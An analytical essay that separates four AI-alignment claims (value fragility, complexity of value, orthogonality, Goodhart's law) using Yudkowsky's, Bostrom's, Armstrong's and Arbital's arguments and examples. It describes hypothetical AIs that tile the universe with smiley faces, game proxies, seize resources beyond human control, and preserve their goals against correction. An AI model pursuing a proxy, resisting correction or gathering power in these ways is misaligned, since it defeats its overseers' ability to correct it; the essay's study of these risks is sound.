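# Value fragility, complexity of value, orthogonality and Goodhart's law: four claims and how they differ

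## The four claims in brief

Value fragility is the claim that small changes in the motives of the agents who shape the future would make that future much worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated it in his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). Most discussion of the claim since then has been about artificial intelligence, and writers usually bring in three other claims. Complexity of value is the claim that human values have no short description. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is the claim that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone makes it a target.

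The four claims are about different things, and a person can consistently accept one while rejecting another. People tend to treat them as a single thesis because all four appear in explanations of why a powerful AI with an innocent-sounding goal might do great harm.

### Terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions for the sake of their results, such as a person, a company or a program that plans. Its final goals are the results it wants for their own sake, not as a means to something else. Writers in this field often represent final goals by a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent then takes the action whose outcome has the highest expected number.

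A utility function is separate from an agent's beliefs. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, compares a civilisation of diverse and mostly happy intelligences with a universe whose matter has mostly become paperclips. Two minds could agree on every fact about both futures and still rank them in opposite orders. The ranking is extra information, which the facts do not supply. (The paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible, is the stock example of a capable agent with a goal nobody shares.)

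Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest on some objective. It can be as weak as picking the best of three job applicants or as strong as searching every physically possible arrangement of matter. Extreme optimisation is a search strong enough to reach outcomes far outside the range in which anyone has seen two objectives agree. A proxy is a measure or objective that someone uses in place of the thing they want, usually because that thing is hard to measure. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research.

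The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. The first million digits of pi also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them, even though they look patternless. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, since no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. Most long strings also have high complexity. There are about 2^80 times as many strings of 1,000 bytes as there are programs of 990 bytes or fewer, so hardly any of those strings can be produced by a program even one per cent shorter than the string.

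A perturbation is a specified change to an agent's motives. It might drop a good, change a good's weight, or distort a concept so that the agent cares about something slightly different from honesty. Dynamics are everything that turns motives into outcomes: how powerful the agents are, how hard they optimise, and who can correct them. Two AIs with identical motives, including the same faulty idea of health, have different dynamics if one advises a single clinic where the doctors can overrule it and the other controls every hospital on Earth. Outcome value is how good the resulting future is by some fixed standard, usually human values.

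### What each claim asserts

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible. The standard statement is in Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which describes intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible agents can vary freely. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so an agent can be extremely intelligent and want only to count the grains of sand on one island. He allows minor exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

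Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), separates a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, for any goal that is feasible to pursue, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be more complicated or less efficient than the difficulty of the goal itself requires. Neither form is a forecast, and Bostrom notes that it may be hard to give an AI the goal one has in mind even if an AI with that goal is logically possible. The thesis applies to benevolent agents as much as to paperclip maximisers.

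Complexity of value is the claim that even the shortest full description of human values is long. The wiki entry *Complexity of value* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, says that human values "have high Kolmogorov complexity". MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) extends this to idealised preferences, the ones people would hold after examining and correcting their own judgements. On that view, the description would still be long if people thought more clearly.

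The description also has to stand on its own. "Do what people would want if they knew more" is a short instruction, but it relies on human brains to supply its content, and that content is long. Arbital's *Complexity of value* excludes such "meta" solutions from the claim. It also sets aside the possibility that a tiny program might pick out human values by rerunning entire evolutionary histories until a species like ours appeared. Running that program would take an enormous amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of sentient species.

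Value fragility is the claim that outcomes are sensitive to changes in motives, and later writers made it precise as a measure of that sensitivity. MIRI compares a goal system to a phone number. Dialing nine of ten digits correctly does not reach someone who is 90% similar to your friend, and a goal system that is 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value. Yudkowsky's original claim was more limited than this comparison suggests. He held that there is more than one component of value whose loss alone would wipe out all value, but he expressly denied that this is true of every component. The claim is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the perturbation and the dynamics. "Small" also needs care, because, as *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out, putting a minus sign in front of a utility function is roughly a one-bit change and yields the worst outcome available, although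 small changes usually have small effects.

Goodhart's law describes how selecting for a measure tends to make it less reliable. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." LessWrong's *Goodhart's Curse* illustrates it with a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3%. Accountants rearrange the balance sheets to meet the legal definition, and the reserve figure becomes a less reliable sign of whether a bank is sound. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and sorts such cases into four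 mechanisms. The law is not specific to AI or human values.

### An AI told to make people happy

MIRI uses "make people happy" as its example of a goal that sounds good but ends badly. It predicts that a self-improving AI with this final goal will turn people's pleasure centres up to maximum. That prediction depends on the answers to several separate questions.

Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI could understand perfectly well that its designers did not have electrodes in mind and still go on maximising stimulation, because its utility function ranks stimulation highest. Another possible agent, equally intelligent, could want people to have good lives. The thesis does not cover which kind of agent a given team of engineers would end up building.

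Complexity concerns how much the engineers would have to write before "happy" meant the happiness people care about. Arbital gives the example of programmers trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe filled with tiny learning algorithms that all receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more correction, a human living in a simulated world. The programmers explain that they want relationships to be real, and the AI then needs to know what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds a fact that does not follow from the earlier ones, and if value is complex, the programmers will have to keep adding such facts for a very long time.

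Value fragility concerns how much value is lost when part of a complete description of human values is missing. Arbital supposes a full specification of 1,000 bytes and an AI that has 950 of them, and suggests that the result may be 0% of the value rather than 95%. The figures are illustrative. The missing part might be the requirement that somebody conscious is there to experience the good life. Yudkowsky's essay gives other examples. A mind without boredom replays one excellent experience until the end of time. A mind that wants the feelings of discovery and love, but does not care whether there is a discovery or a lover, settles for the feelings.

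All of these stories assume an agent with enormous power whom nobody can stop. If the mind without boredom only chose the music at a care home, the harm would be a repetitive programme that lasted until someone complained. The same value is missing in both settings, so the difference in harm comes entirely from how much power the agent has and whether anyone can stop it.

The programmers might also skip the description and pick something they can measure, such as smiles, which correlate fairly well with happiness among ordinary people. In Yudkowsky's 2015 version of the story, the AI learns from examples of smiling humans. At first it makes existing people smile, so the method appears to work. Once it can build molecular machinery, it covers the universe in microscopic smiley faces. Goodhart's law applies here because the link between smiles and happiness held in the cases the designers had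 seen, and strong selection for smiles took the AI outside those cases. According to LessWrong, the relation is lopsided. An AI that aimed at true happiness would also produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, though only a minute fraction of the possible number, while an AI that aimed at smiles would produce almost no happiness.

In Neth's numerical example, only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, and the value of a state is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Because beauty is hard to measure, the optimiser maximises x alone. If it starts at x = 3 and y = 3, where the total is 6, it can raise happiness to about 3.6 without reducing beauty, which lifts the total to about 6.6. After that, more happiness requires less beauty, and the optimiser ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. The proxy has risen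 throughout, but the total has fallen to about 4.25, well below where it began. If the optimiser starts at x = 2 and y = 2 instead, the same end point is slightly better than the original total of 4. Whether the proxy does net harm here depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected good can fall.

### Evidence against one claim, offered against another

The reference works divide these claims differently. MIRI lists orthogonality, complexity and fragility as separate theses, while Arbital makes fragility one of three parts of complexity. LessWrong's wiki redirects "Fragility of value" to its page on complexity, where a single paragraph covers orthogonality, Kolmogorov complexity and what would happen to a world under a badly built AI. Arbital does keep complexity separate from orthogonality, and gives a good reason. If the right goal were very simple to write down, building a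 benevolent AI might be fairly easy, even though paperclip maximisers would also be possible.

Running the claims together matters most when someone produces evidence, because a finding that damages one claim can leave its neighbour untouched.

| Claim | What would count against it | What it can survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonality thesis | A proof that high intelligence rules out a wide range of final goals | A highly intelligent AI that treats people well |
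| Complexity of value | A short, self-contained description of what people value on reflection | An AI that learns human values from a great many examples |
| Value fragility | Agents with slightly altered motives who still bring about most of the value, under the dynamics in question | A short description of human values |
| Goodhart's law | Proxies that go on tracking their goals under strong selection | A proxy that tracks its goal closely while nobody selects on it |

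An early exchange of this kind concerned the smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky quotes the proposal in *Magical Categories*. When Yudkowsky suggested that the galaxy could end up tiled with tiny smiling pictures, Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human one.

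This reply has some force against that particular picture. If the trained network gives tiny drawings a low score, an AI that maximises the score has no reason to make them. But Hibbard's evidence is about what a machine can recognise. It does not make the description of happiness any shorter, since a trained network is itself a long description, and it gives no reason to think that an intelligent agent must care about the distinctions it can draw. It also does not settle the Goodhart question. A network that sorts every photograph correctly might still give its highest score to something that appeared in none of them, so accuracy on photographs is poor evidence about what a powerful search for high scores would find.

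## 2007 to 2016: complexity and fragility argued from the same examples

Yudkowsky argued for complexity before he argued for fragility, using a story that contains no AI. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a particular outcome happens. The owner can also give it graded preferences. If the Pump resets 99% of the futures in which a coin lands heads and only 1% of those in which the coin lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. The Pump doesn't understand coins or anything else, and makes some futures more probable than others by following whatever rule the owner enters.

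In the story, the owner's mother is inside a burning building, and the owner, who uses a wheelchair, cannot go in to rescue her. The Pump does not accept English, so the owner holds up a photograph of her and enters a rule that favours futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which scores very well under the rule. If the owner adds a rule against explosions, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Each new exception only blocks a disaster that somebody has already thought of. Yudkowsky argues that people never consider plans they would find appalling, such as blowing up the building, so they do not think to forbid them.

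He then asks what a complete rule would have to cover. The owner wants his mother alive, but also healthy and not traumatised. Saving her would be worth the life of the family dog, though it would be better to save both. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be worth losing every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether the answer changes if she has a terminal illness and eighteen months to live. Since a brain is finite, a finite description could capture every judgement it would make on such questions, but he sees no reason to expect a short one. In a preface he added in 2024, he wrote that the story is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters for what a superintelligence would have to want. He denied that it was ever about what a superintelligence could understand.

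The story is good evidence for complexity. It also contains a Goodhart failure, because distance from the building goes with safety when people leave by the door, but not once the Pump selects for the greatest distance. It is much weaker evidence for fragility, since giving the Pump one number out of everything the owner cares about is a large change to the owner's motives. Smaller omissions in the story lead to smaller losses. Yudkowsky imagines a giant purple monster carrying the mother out, and ranks this below a rescue by a fireman, because it would traumatise her, but well above leaving her to burn. An owner who forgot to mention fright, or the dog, could still get a living mother back.

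Even so, he concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." His reason is that nobody can tell in advance which values they will need to judge the path a powerful wish-granter takes. This is a serious concern for anyone who has to write everything down beforehand, but it is compatible with most single omissions doing little harm, as long as a few are disastrous and nobody knows which.

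### Futures with one thing missing

*Value is Fragile* (2009) instead describes minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. Yudkowsky's central claim is that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals, and from the standards by which people revise their morals, "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand, but he thinks such a galaxy will come about only if someone with the power to shape it wants it. An agent that wants paperclips has no reason to preserve wonder, and if it takes over, nobody who values wonder will be able to bring it back.

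The essay sets out only part of its argument. Yudkowsky says that it relies on about three quarters of his earlier posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he asks readers to assume they have read those posts. Someone who reads only the essay has three examples to go on, and they do not all support the same claim.

The example of a mind without boredom, which replays one superb experience until the end of time, mainly supports fragility. It specifies both the perturbation (one value is missing) and the dynamics (the mind controls everything within its reach forever), and the loss is nearly total. It adds only a little to the case for complexity, by showing that a taste for novelty does not follow from a taste for good experiences. How bad this future is depends on how one values repetition. Someone who believes that the billionth identical moment of joy is as good as the first would call it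 excellent. If repetition adds nothing, the whole future is worth only one superb experience, which is very little compared with what a galaxy could hold.

Some readers thought boredom would arise anyway, because an agent that keeps doing the same thing will miss better ways of reaching its goals. Yudkowsky answers with the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A gambler facing a row of slot machines should try several, but has little reason to leave one once it has clearly paid best. Yudkowsky expects most utility maximisers to explore as much as is efficient and then spend nearly all their time on the best option found so far. Human boredom is different because people want a steady supply of new things for its own sake.

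He used the boredom example again in a 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. In the LessWrong thread announcing it, a commenter objected that expanding through a galaxy is an enormous task and that exploring how to do it would take a very long time, so it is baseless to call such a future boring and worthless. The commenter found a real gap, because the amount of variety that survives will depend on the agent's goal, which the example doesn't specify. But exploring how to expand would mostly produce variety in engineering and wouldn't give anybody a varied life.

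The future without consciousness is the most convincing of the three examples. An agent with every human value except concern for subjective experience keeps making real discoveries, but no one is there to enjoy them. Pleasure, friendship and contentment all depend on consciousness, so a single omission removes most of what people care about. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether such an agent is possible. The example does not support complexity, however, because a simple value could be lost in the same way. If pleasure were the only thing of value, which is about as simple as a theory of value can be, all value would still be lost if an AI produced the outward signs of pleasure in machines that felt nothing.

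The example of contact with reality, by contrast, supports complexity better than fragility. A mind that wants only the feelings of discovery, love and helpfulness becomes what Yudkowsky calls its own experience machine, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device for supplying any experience a person might want. If people care about having real friends as well as about the feeling of friendship, a description of their values that mentions only feelings is incomplete, which is evidence for complexity. The size of the loss is more open to dispute. A hedonist would say that nothing has been lost, and many people who would refuse to enter the machine might still prefer a universe of happy illusions to an empty one. Yudkowsky considers the feeling of discovery worthless without any discovery, so for him the loss is total. Someone can reject that verdict and still accept the rest of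 the example.

The comparison with a telephone number, which LessWrong's wiki and MIRI's 2013 list both use, does not appear in the 2009 essay. It illustrates only fragility, because a telephone number is not complex in any interesting way. Its ten digits hold about 33 bits of information, roughly as much as four typed characters. A wrong digit matters because telephone companies usually assign numbers that differ by one digit to people who have no connection to each other. With map coordinates, someone who gets the last digit of a latitude wrong may still arrive within a few metres of the right place. The comparison explains what fragility would mean, but it gives no reason to think that a small change in motives would change outcomes the way a wrong digit changes who answers the phone.

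Yudkowsky's 2011 paper joined the two claims in its title. The short version, published in conference proceedings as *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), is about people who hear of the problem of making a superintelligent AI safe and immediately propose a simple design to solve it. Yudkowsky thinks the problem has a solution, but not a simple one, and recommends that the AI learn and inherit human values in detail, as a starting point for further reflection. The title of the long version calls complex values "required", which goes beyond saying that human values are complex, because they could have a very long description while a much simpler goal brought about most of what people want. One comment quoted in the thread about the paper called simple goals a straw man, since even Hibbard had something complicated in mind when he proposed machines that keep people happy. That seems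 fair to Hibbard, but other people had proposed very simple accounts of value.

### Arbital's three sub-propositions

Arbital's entry on complexity of value makes these arguments more systematic. It begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. To test whether something on the list, such as freedom, matters only as a means to happiness, Arbital asks what a powerful agent would do if it cared only about happiness. An agent that could make only small changes might give people a little more freedom, since freedom tends to make people happier. An agent with enough power would instead make a huge number of brains and set them to maximum happiness. Freedom plays no part in that plan, so anyone who regrets its absence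 must value freedom apart from the happiness it brings.

Arbital argues that values have no simple core, so a long list of them can't be given a short explanation as the motions of the planets can. Good factual reasoning does have a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Brains that natural selection shaped for questions such as where to find fruit and who is plotting against whom could therefore later work out general relativity. If values lack such a core, an AI trained to act well on three kinds of problem may act badly on a fourth, even if its factual understanding carries over perfectly.

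According to Arbital's entry, three narrower propositions would together imply complexity of value. One of these, intrinsic complexity, is that what people want from an AI amounts to a large number of independent facts that no simple rule generates. The programmers' endless attempts to explain worthwhile happiness are an example. The entry suggests that fully defining what people want by hand would be at least as hard as writing out a rule for recognising pictures of cats.

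Incompressibility is the proposition that every attempt to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fails, and that no simple instruction will happen to produce highly valuable outcomes either. Arbital gives two examples of failed reductions: Jeremy Bentham reduced value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber reduced it to the compression of sensory information. The entry argues that because hardly any long strings have a short program, people should expect any new reduction to fail before they examine it. This argument is flawed because it treats human values as a string picked at random. The digits of pi, for example, were not picked at random, and a short program can generate them.

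LessWrong's wiki has a better argument. Natural selection gave people separate psychological drives, which keep operating whether or not they still serve the function they evolved for. Nobody designed the brain around a single goal, so it would be a strange coincidence if its drives added up to one. Human motives are therefore unlikely to have a simple summary. The argument is less decisive about the values people would hold on reflection, because they might decide to discard some of their drives.

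The remaining proposition, fragility, is that the value an exact specification produces falls quickly as the specification changes. Arbital suggests that 950 correct bytes out of 1,000 might yield 0% of the value. It supports this with the example of the missing conscious observer and offers no model or measurement.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much an agent's motives have changed. If the 1,000 bytes were the shortest program for human values, they would contain no redundancy, and deleting fifty at random would most likely leave a program that did not run. The example works only if the missing fifty bytes contain exactly one complete requirement and the other 950 work without it. A different fifty bytes might contain the human preference for certain melodies. Deleting those would also remove five per cent of the program, but nobody would expect the two losses to be equal.

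Unlike MIRI's list, Arbital makes fragility part of complexity. Under Arbital's definition, complexity of value is true if there is no reliably knowable way to give an AI a short goal that achieves enough of the possible value. Elsewhere the entry suggests 90% as enough, or even 20%. This makes the thesis a claim about outcomes. A long, incompressible description of human values does not establish it, because a short goal might still achieve 20% of the value, or 90%. Arbital needs fragility to rule that out. A critic who showed that value is robust would therefore remove Arbital's argument for complexity in this sense, even if human values still had no short description.

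One reader of the Arbital entry doubted that degrees of complexity matter much in practice. The reader wrote that even if everybody were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular definition of what they wanted. Someone replied on the same page that the difficulty also arises in modest jobs, such as getting an AI to paint all the cars pink without it going on to fill galaxies with pink cars. The goals in both examples are simple, which suggests that part of the difficulty of giving an AI a goal has nothing to do with how many things people value.

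### From many parts to total loss

Suppose the value of the future is the sum of a hundred goods, each worth one per cent of the best possible total. An AI that ignored one good and pursued the rest would lose at most one per cent of that total, provided none of the goods can turn negative. With a thousand equal goods, the loss would be at most a tenth of a per cent. If value adds up in this way, having more parts makes each omission less serious, so complexity is a reason to expect robustness.

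Even if value has many parts, losing one destroys all value only if no amount of the others can make up for it. The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* gives a simple model of this, in which value has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and the total equals the smallest of them. If the programmers forget to include autonomy, the AI maximises the smallest of the other ninety-nine and never raises autonomy above zero. The total is then zero, however much friendship and love there is.

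The same post shows that the harm depends heavily on the kind of change. Suppose an unwanted term that always lies between zero and one is added to the complete utility function, with all hundred components. An AI that maximises the sum will lose at most one unit of the original value, because it can gain at most one unit from the extra term. If one unit is small, the world will be fine. The post concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them and fairly robust afterwards. Forgetting autonomy looks like a small slip on the page, but the resulting utility function is very different from the original because it gives top marks to worlds that the original scores at zero.

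Taking the smallest component is an extreme way of combining goods. A commenter on the post pointed out that an AI that did this might refuse a thousandfold improvement in nearly everything because it would slightly reduce one component. People do not behave like that. In Yudkowsky's story, the owner of the Outcome Pump would accept the dog's death to save the mother.

The best defence of the premise is that trades like this happen when people already have some of everything. A person with plenty of food and water will swap a little of one for a little of the other, but no amount of food will keep someone alive who has no water. Consciousness seems to be like water, because the other goods need it and so cannot replace it. Contact with reality may be partly like this, if love matters much less when the beloved does not exist. The premise also need not hold for every part, since Yudkowsky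 claims only that more than one omission would be fatal. If five parts in a hundred were essential, an AI that lacked one part at random would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an AI that lacked ten would have about a 42% chance. Since nobody has a list of the essential parts, this would be a good reason for care, but it would not show that any small change is catastrophic.

Several people objected early on that much of the complexity may not matter. Even LessWrong's wiki says that only some human values may be morally relevant, and that these might form a manageable subset. A complete description of a human brain would include the tendency of some people with Tourette's syndrome to curse at random, and exactly how easily others get addicted to gambling. Few people would want a future civilisation to preserve either. If reflection removed enough such details, the remaining values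 might be simple, in which case the claim that human value is complex would be false.

*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a LessWrong post from early 2010, accepts that human values are complex but argues against inferring fragility from that. It begins with an alien who has all the values of a typical human but wants above all to fill the universe with matter in a state of permanent orgasm. As long as he can't do this, he behaves much like anyone else. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the AI will make a very simple universe, even though his values are slightly more complex than a human's.

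People may be more like the alien than they suppose. Most human wants stop growing at some point. A person with the resources of a galaxy would soon have all the meals, clothes and reputation they could use, and only a few desires might still be unsatisfied. If so, an AI with just those few values could deliver almost everything people want, and programmers might be able to write them in by hand. The post leaves open whether human values are like this. It also acknowledges that the argument assumes values add together. If a value that is easy to satisfy multiplies the others, as consciousness arguably does, then the AI must have it too. Leaving out one of the few desires that keep growing would also lose a great deal of value. On this view, value is fragile to only a few omissions, which is compatible with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2009.

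Neglecting even an essential good causes a disaster only if the neglect makes that good disappear. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* observed that no one is trying to maximise carbon dioxide, yet the modern world produces a great deal of it. An AI might likewise produce autonomy or novelty as a by-product. The reply was that by-products are a tiny selection of what is possible, since industry makes only a few of all possible molecules in bulk. This reply is stronger the more thoroughly the AI rearranges the world. A weak agent leaves most things alone, including most of what people value. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing about machine ethics, start from the opposite case, an AI that improves itself until humans can no longer stop it from achieving its goals.

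Another commenter on the post returned to the example of telephone numbers. Someone who tries to memorise twelve digits before writing them down will probably make a mistake. Writing each digit as one hears it is safer, and safer still if the speaker can point out errors. The commenter concluded that fragility is a property of the process of giving an AI its values, particularly of loading them all at once. Most children acquire a good enough morality through years of correction, and adults with an imperfect understanding of each other's values get along by saying when something annoys them. Arbital also describes error correction as necessary, because values are fragile. But a very intelligent agent with slightly wrong values may prefer to keep them, so Arbital adds that the agent's own preferences must include accepting correction.

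## 2012 to 2016: orthogonality stated, and what it leaves unproved

Yudkowsky's stories about futures with one thing missing depend on an agent that never restores it. The mind without boredom has to become clever enough to run a galaxy without ever deciding that repetition is a waste. Many people doubt this because they expect such a clever mind to notice its mistake. The orthogonality thesis is the standard reply.

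Bostrom begins his 2012 defence of the thesis by warning that experience with human minds is a poor guide to what an intelligent mind must want. Although the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring if it had evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these.

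One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that intelligence brings moral beliefs and moral beliefs bring motivation. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, the objection fails, but Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he offers three other possibilities. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its moral beliefs produced. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the moral beliefs at all. Or it might be built so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

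Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence also makes the thesis easier to defend. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, and says only that such a man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. Someone who believes that a fully rational person must want the right things can therefore accept the thesis, because it is only about skill at prediction and planning.

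Bostrom also thought that knowing how an AI was made could help predict its goals, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. If its designers are competent, it will probably have the goal they meant to give it. If they copy it from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them.

A year later Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version because he thought that the original, "taken literally, is false". Like Bostrom, he excludes the wish to be stupid, along with any other goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complicated for an agent to function with, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to identify. His thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining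 goals. He drops any claim that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent develops.

His main argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that pursues any reward signal about as well as possible. No real computer could run AIXI. But suppose such an agent had some goal G and tried to accomplish it by designing an AI that could exist in our world. If it could succeed, then an intelligent AI with goal G is possible, even though the designer is not. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goal this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to succeed.

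Armstrong makes a weaker claim about the AIs that people could build. He argues only that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on their final goals. He thinks that if people can build a human-level AI at all, they could probably give it any goal that some human has had, and humans have included saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed watching executions. He says this sort of evidence makes the orthogonality thesis more likely for such AIs but doesn't prove it.

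A society that pursues G because of a threat or a bribe wants G only as a means, so its success doesn't show that an agent could want G for its own sake and be just as capable. The strong form of the thesis on Arbital covers this case. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip people made, people would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would yield, or looking for a better plan. An agent that simply wanted paperclips would face the same questions and should answer them equally well. The strong form therefore denies that the agent needs a defect that keeps it from seeing how pointless paperclips are and makes it worse at other things too.

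Both the weak and strong forms are about the whole range of possible designs. Arbital notes that a cut-down version of AIXI can only have goals about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to give it the goal of creating diamonds. The thesis can therefore be true even though a team that knows only one way to build AI may find some goals easy to install and others impossible to install with that method.

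### A benevolent AI is possible too

The thesis covers kind goals as well as strange ones. MIRI relies on this when it says that, "by the Orthogonality Thesis", people can build a Friendly AI, its term for a safe and benevolent AI. Arbital gives two reasons to discuss the thesis. One is that a nice AI is possible, and the other is that if people tried to build one and failed, the AI they got would not decide to be nice anyway.

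The argument that an agent will keep its goals applies to good goals as well as bad ones. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to be murdered. Arbital uses this example to explain why a paperclip maximiser would not turn itself into something kinder. A kind superintelligence would have the same reason to remain kind.

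MIRI's wording goes a little further than the thesis allows, because a benevolent agent may exist among all possible designs without anyone being able to build it. Arbital treats it as a separate proposition that at least one method of building advanced AI is feasible for humans and lets them choose the goal.

In a discussion on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called 99% confidence in orthogonality much too high, but he thought that most plausible ways for it to be false would be bad news. If some goals turned out to be impossible for a powerful AI, he thought human values were more likely to be among them than maximizing paperclips. One possibility was that powerful AIs could keep only goals about their own sensory data, because those might be the only goals that anyone could supervise properly while retraining an AI. Orthogonality would then be false, and a benevolent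 AI might be impossible.

### Orthogonality among the five theses

MIRI's 2013 list has two more theses besides orthogonality, complexity and fragility. The intelligence explosion thesis is that a sufficiently smart AI can improve itself very far, very quickly. The convergent instrumental goals thesis is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as matter and energy. Each of the five theses rules out a different way things might turn out well.

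| Thesis | What it adds | What might happen if it were false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence explosion | An AI may become far more capable than people | A faulty AI might stay weak enough for people to correct |
| Orthogonality | Greater intelligence does not by itself improve an AI's goals | A capable AI might drop a bad goal once it understood what was wrong with it |
| Convergent instrumental goals | An AI with almost any goal has a use for the resources people need | An AI with a strange goal might leave people alone |
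| Complexity of value | A good goal takes a long description, so nobody will hit on it by accident | Programmers might write a good goal in a few lines |
| Value fragility | A goal that is nearly right can still lose almost all the value | Getting most of the description right might be enough |

This case needs orthogonality, but orthogonality does not establish where an AI's goals will come from or how much they will differ from human ones. Two people could agree that intelligence never repairs a bad goal and still disagree about whether a goal system that is 90% correct would lead to a good future.

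MIRI's own text limits the claim that value is fragile. It recommends what Bostrom called indirect normativity, in which an AI works out what people would want by studying and idealising their decisions, so nobody has to list good things. Suppose two projects both do this correctly, but the researchers on one are 20% nicer and kinder. MIRI hopes the results would have about equal expected value. It therefore expects that value can be fragile to a change in the AI's goals but robust to a similar change in its builders' motives. A claim that value is fragile has to specify which of these is changing.

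### From possible goals to nearby ones

People sometimes argue that because goals can vary freely, an AI whose goals are nearly right will be a disaster. This runs together three statements:

- Bad goals are possible for an intelligent agent.
- A goal drawn at random would be bad.
- A goal close to human values would be bad.

Only the last is value fragility. The weak form of orthogonality gives the first, and neither form gives the others.

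MIRI also lists the statement about random goals, but under complexity. MIRI says that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. To see why complexity matters, suppose that goals are computer programs and that someone writes one by tossing a coin for every bit. The chance of producing one particular program of 1,000 bytes is 1 in 2^8000. If human values have no shorter description than that, nobody will produce them this way.

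This calculation covers only an exact match, and many other programs might also lead to something worthwhile. MIRI describes the target as "a diverse civilization of sentient beings leading interesting lives", which is much broader than human values in every detail. MIRI's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that goals in this broader class are also rare. That is plausible, since most random programs would have nothing to do with sentient beings, but it doesn't follow from human values having a long description.

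Counting possible minds also doesn't show how common any particular goal is among them. Arbital observes that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and therefore that many chances for some mind to want paperclips. There are just as many chances for some mind to be kind, so the count makes it likely that the possible minds include both.

Nobody plans to choose an AI's goal at random. Armstrong points out that a particular team will build the first AIs, with particular methods and aims, and will probably concentrate on a narrow range of possible goals. He thinks the thesis is useful to such a team mainly as a warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

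A gun can point in any direction, but people at a shooting range mostly hit somewhere near the target because they aim. The gun's freedom to turn is a reason to aim carefully, not evidence that the shooter is a bad shot. It also doesn't show how much harm a small miss would do. A shot that lands five centimetres to the left loses a few points on a paper target, but it could kill someone standing next to the target. Value fragility is the claim that the future is like the second case, where a small miss can do great harm.

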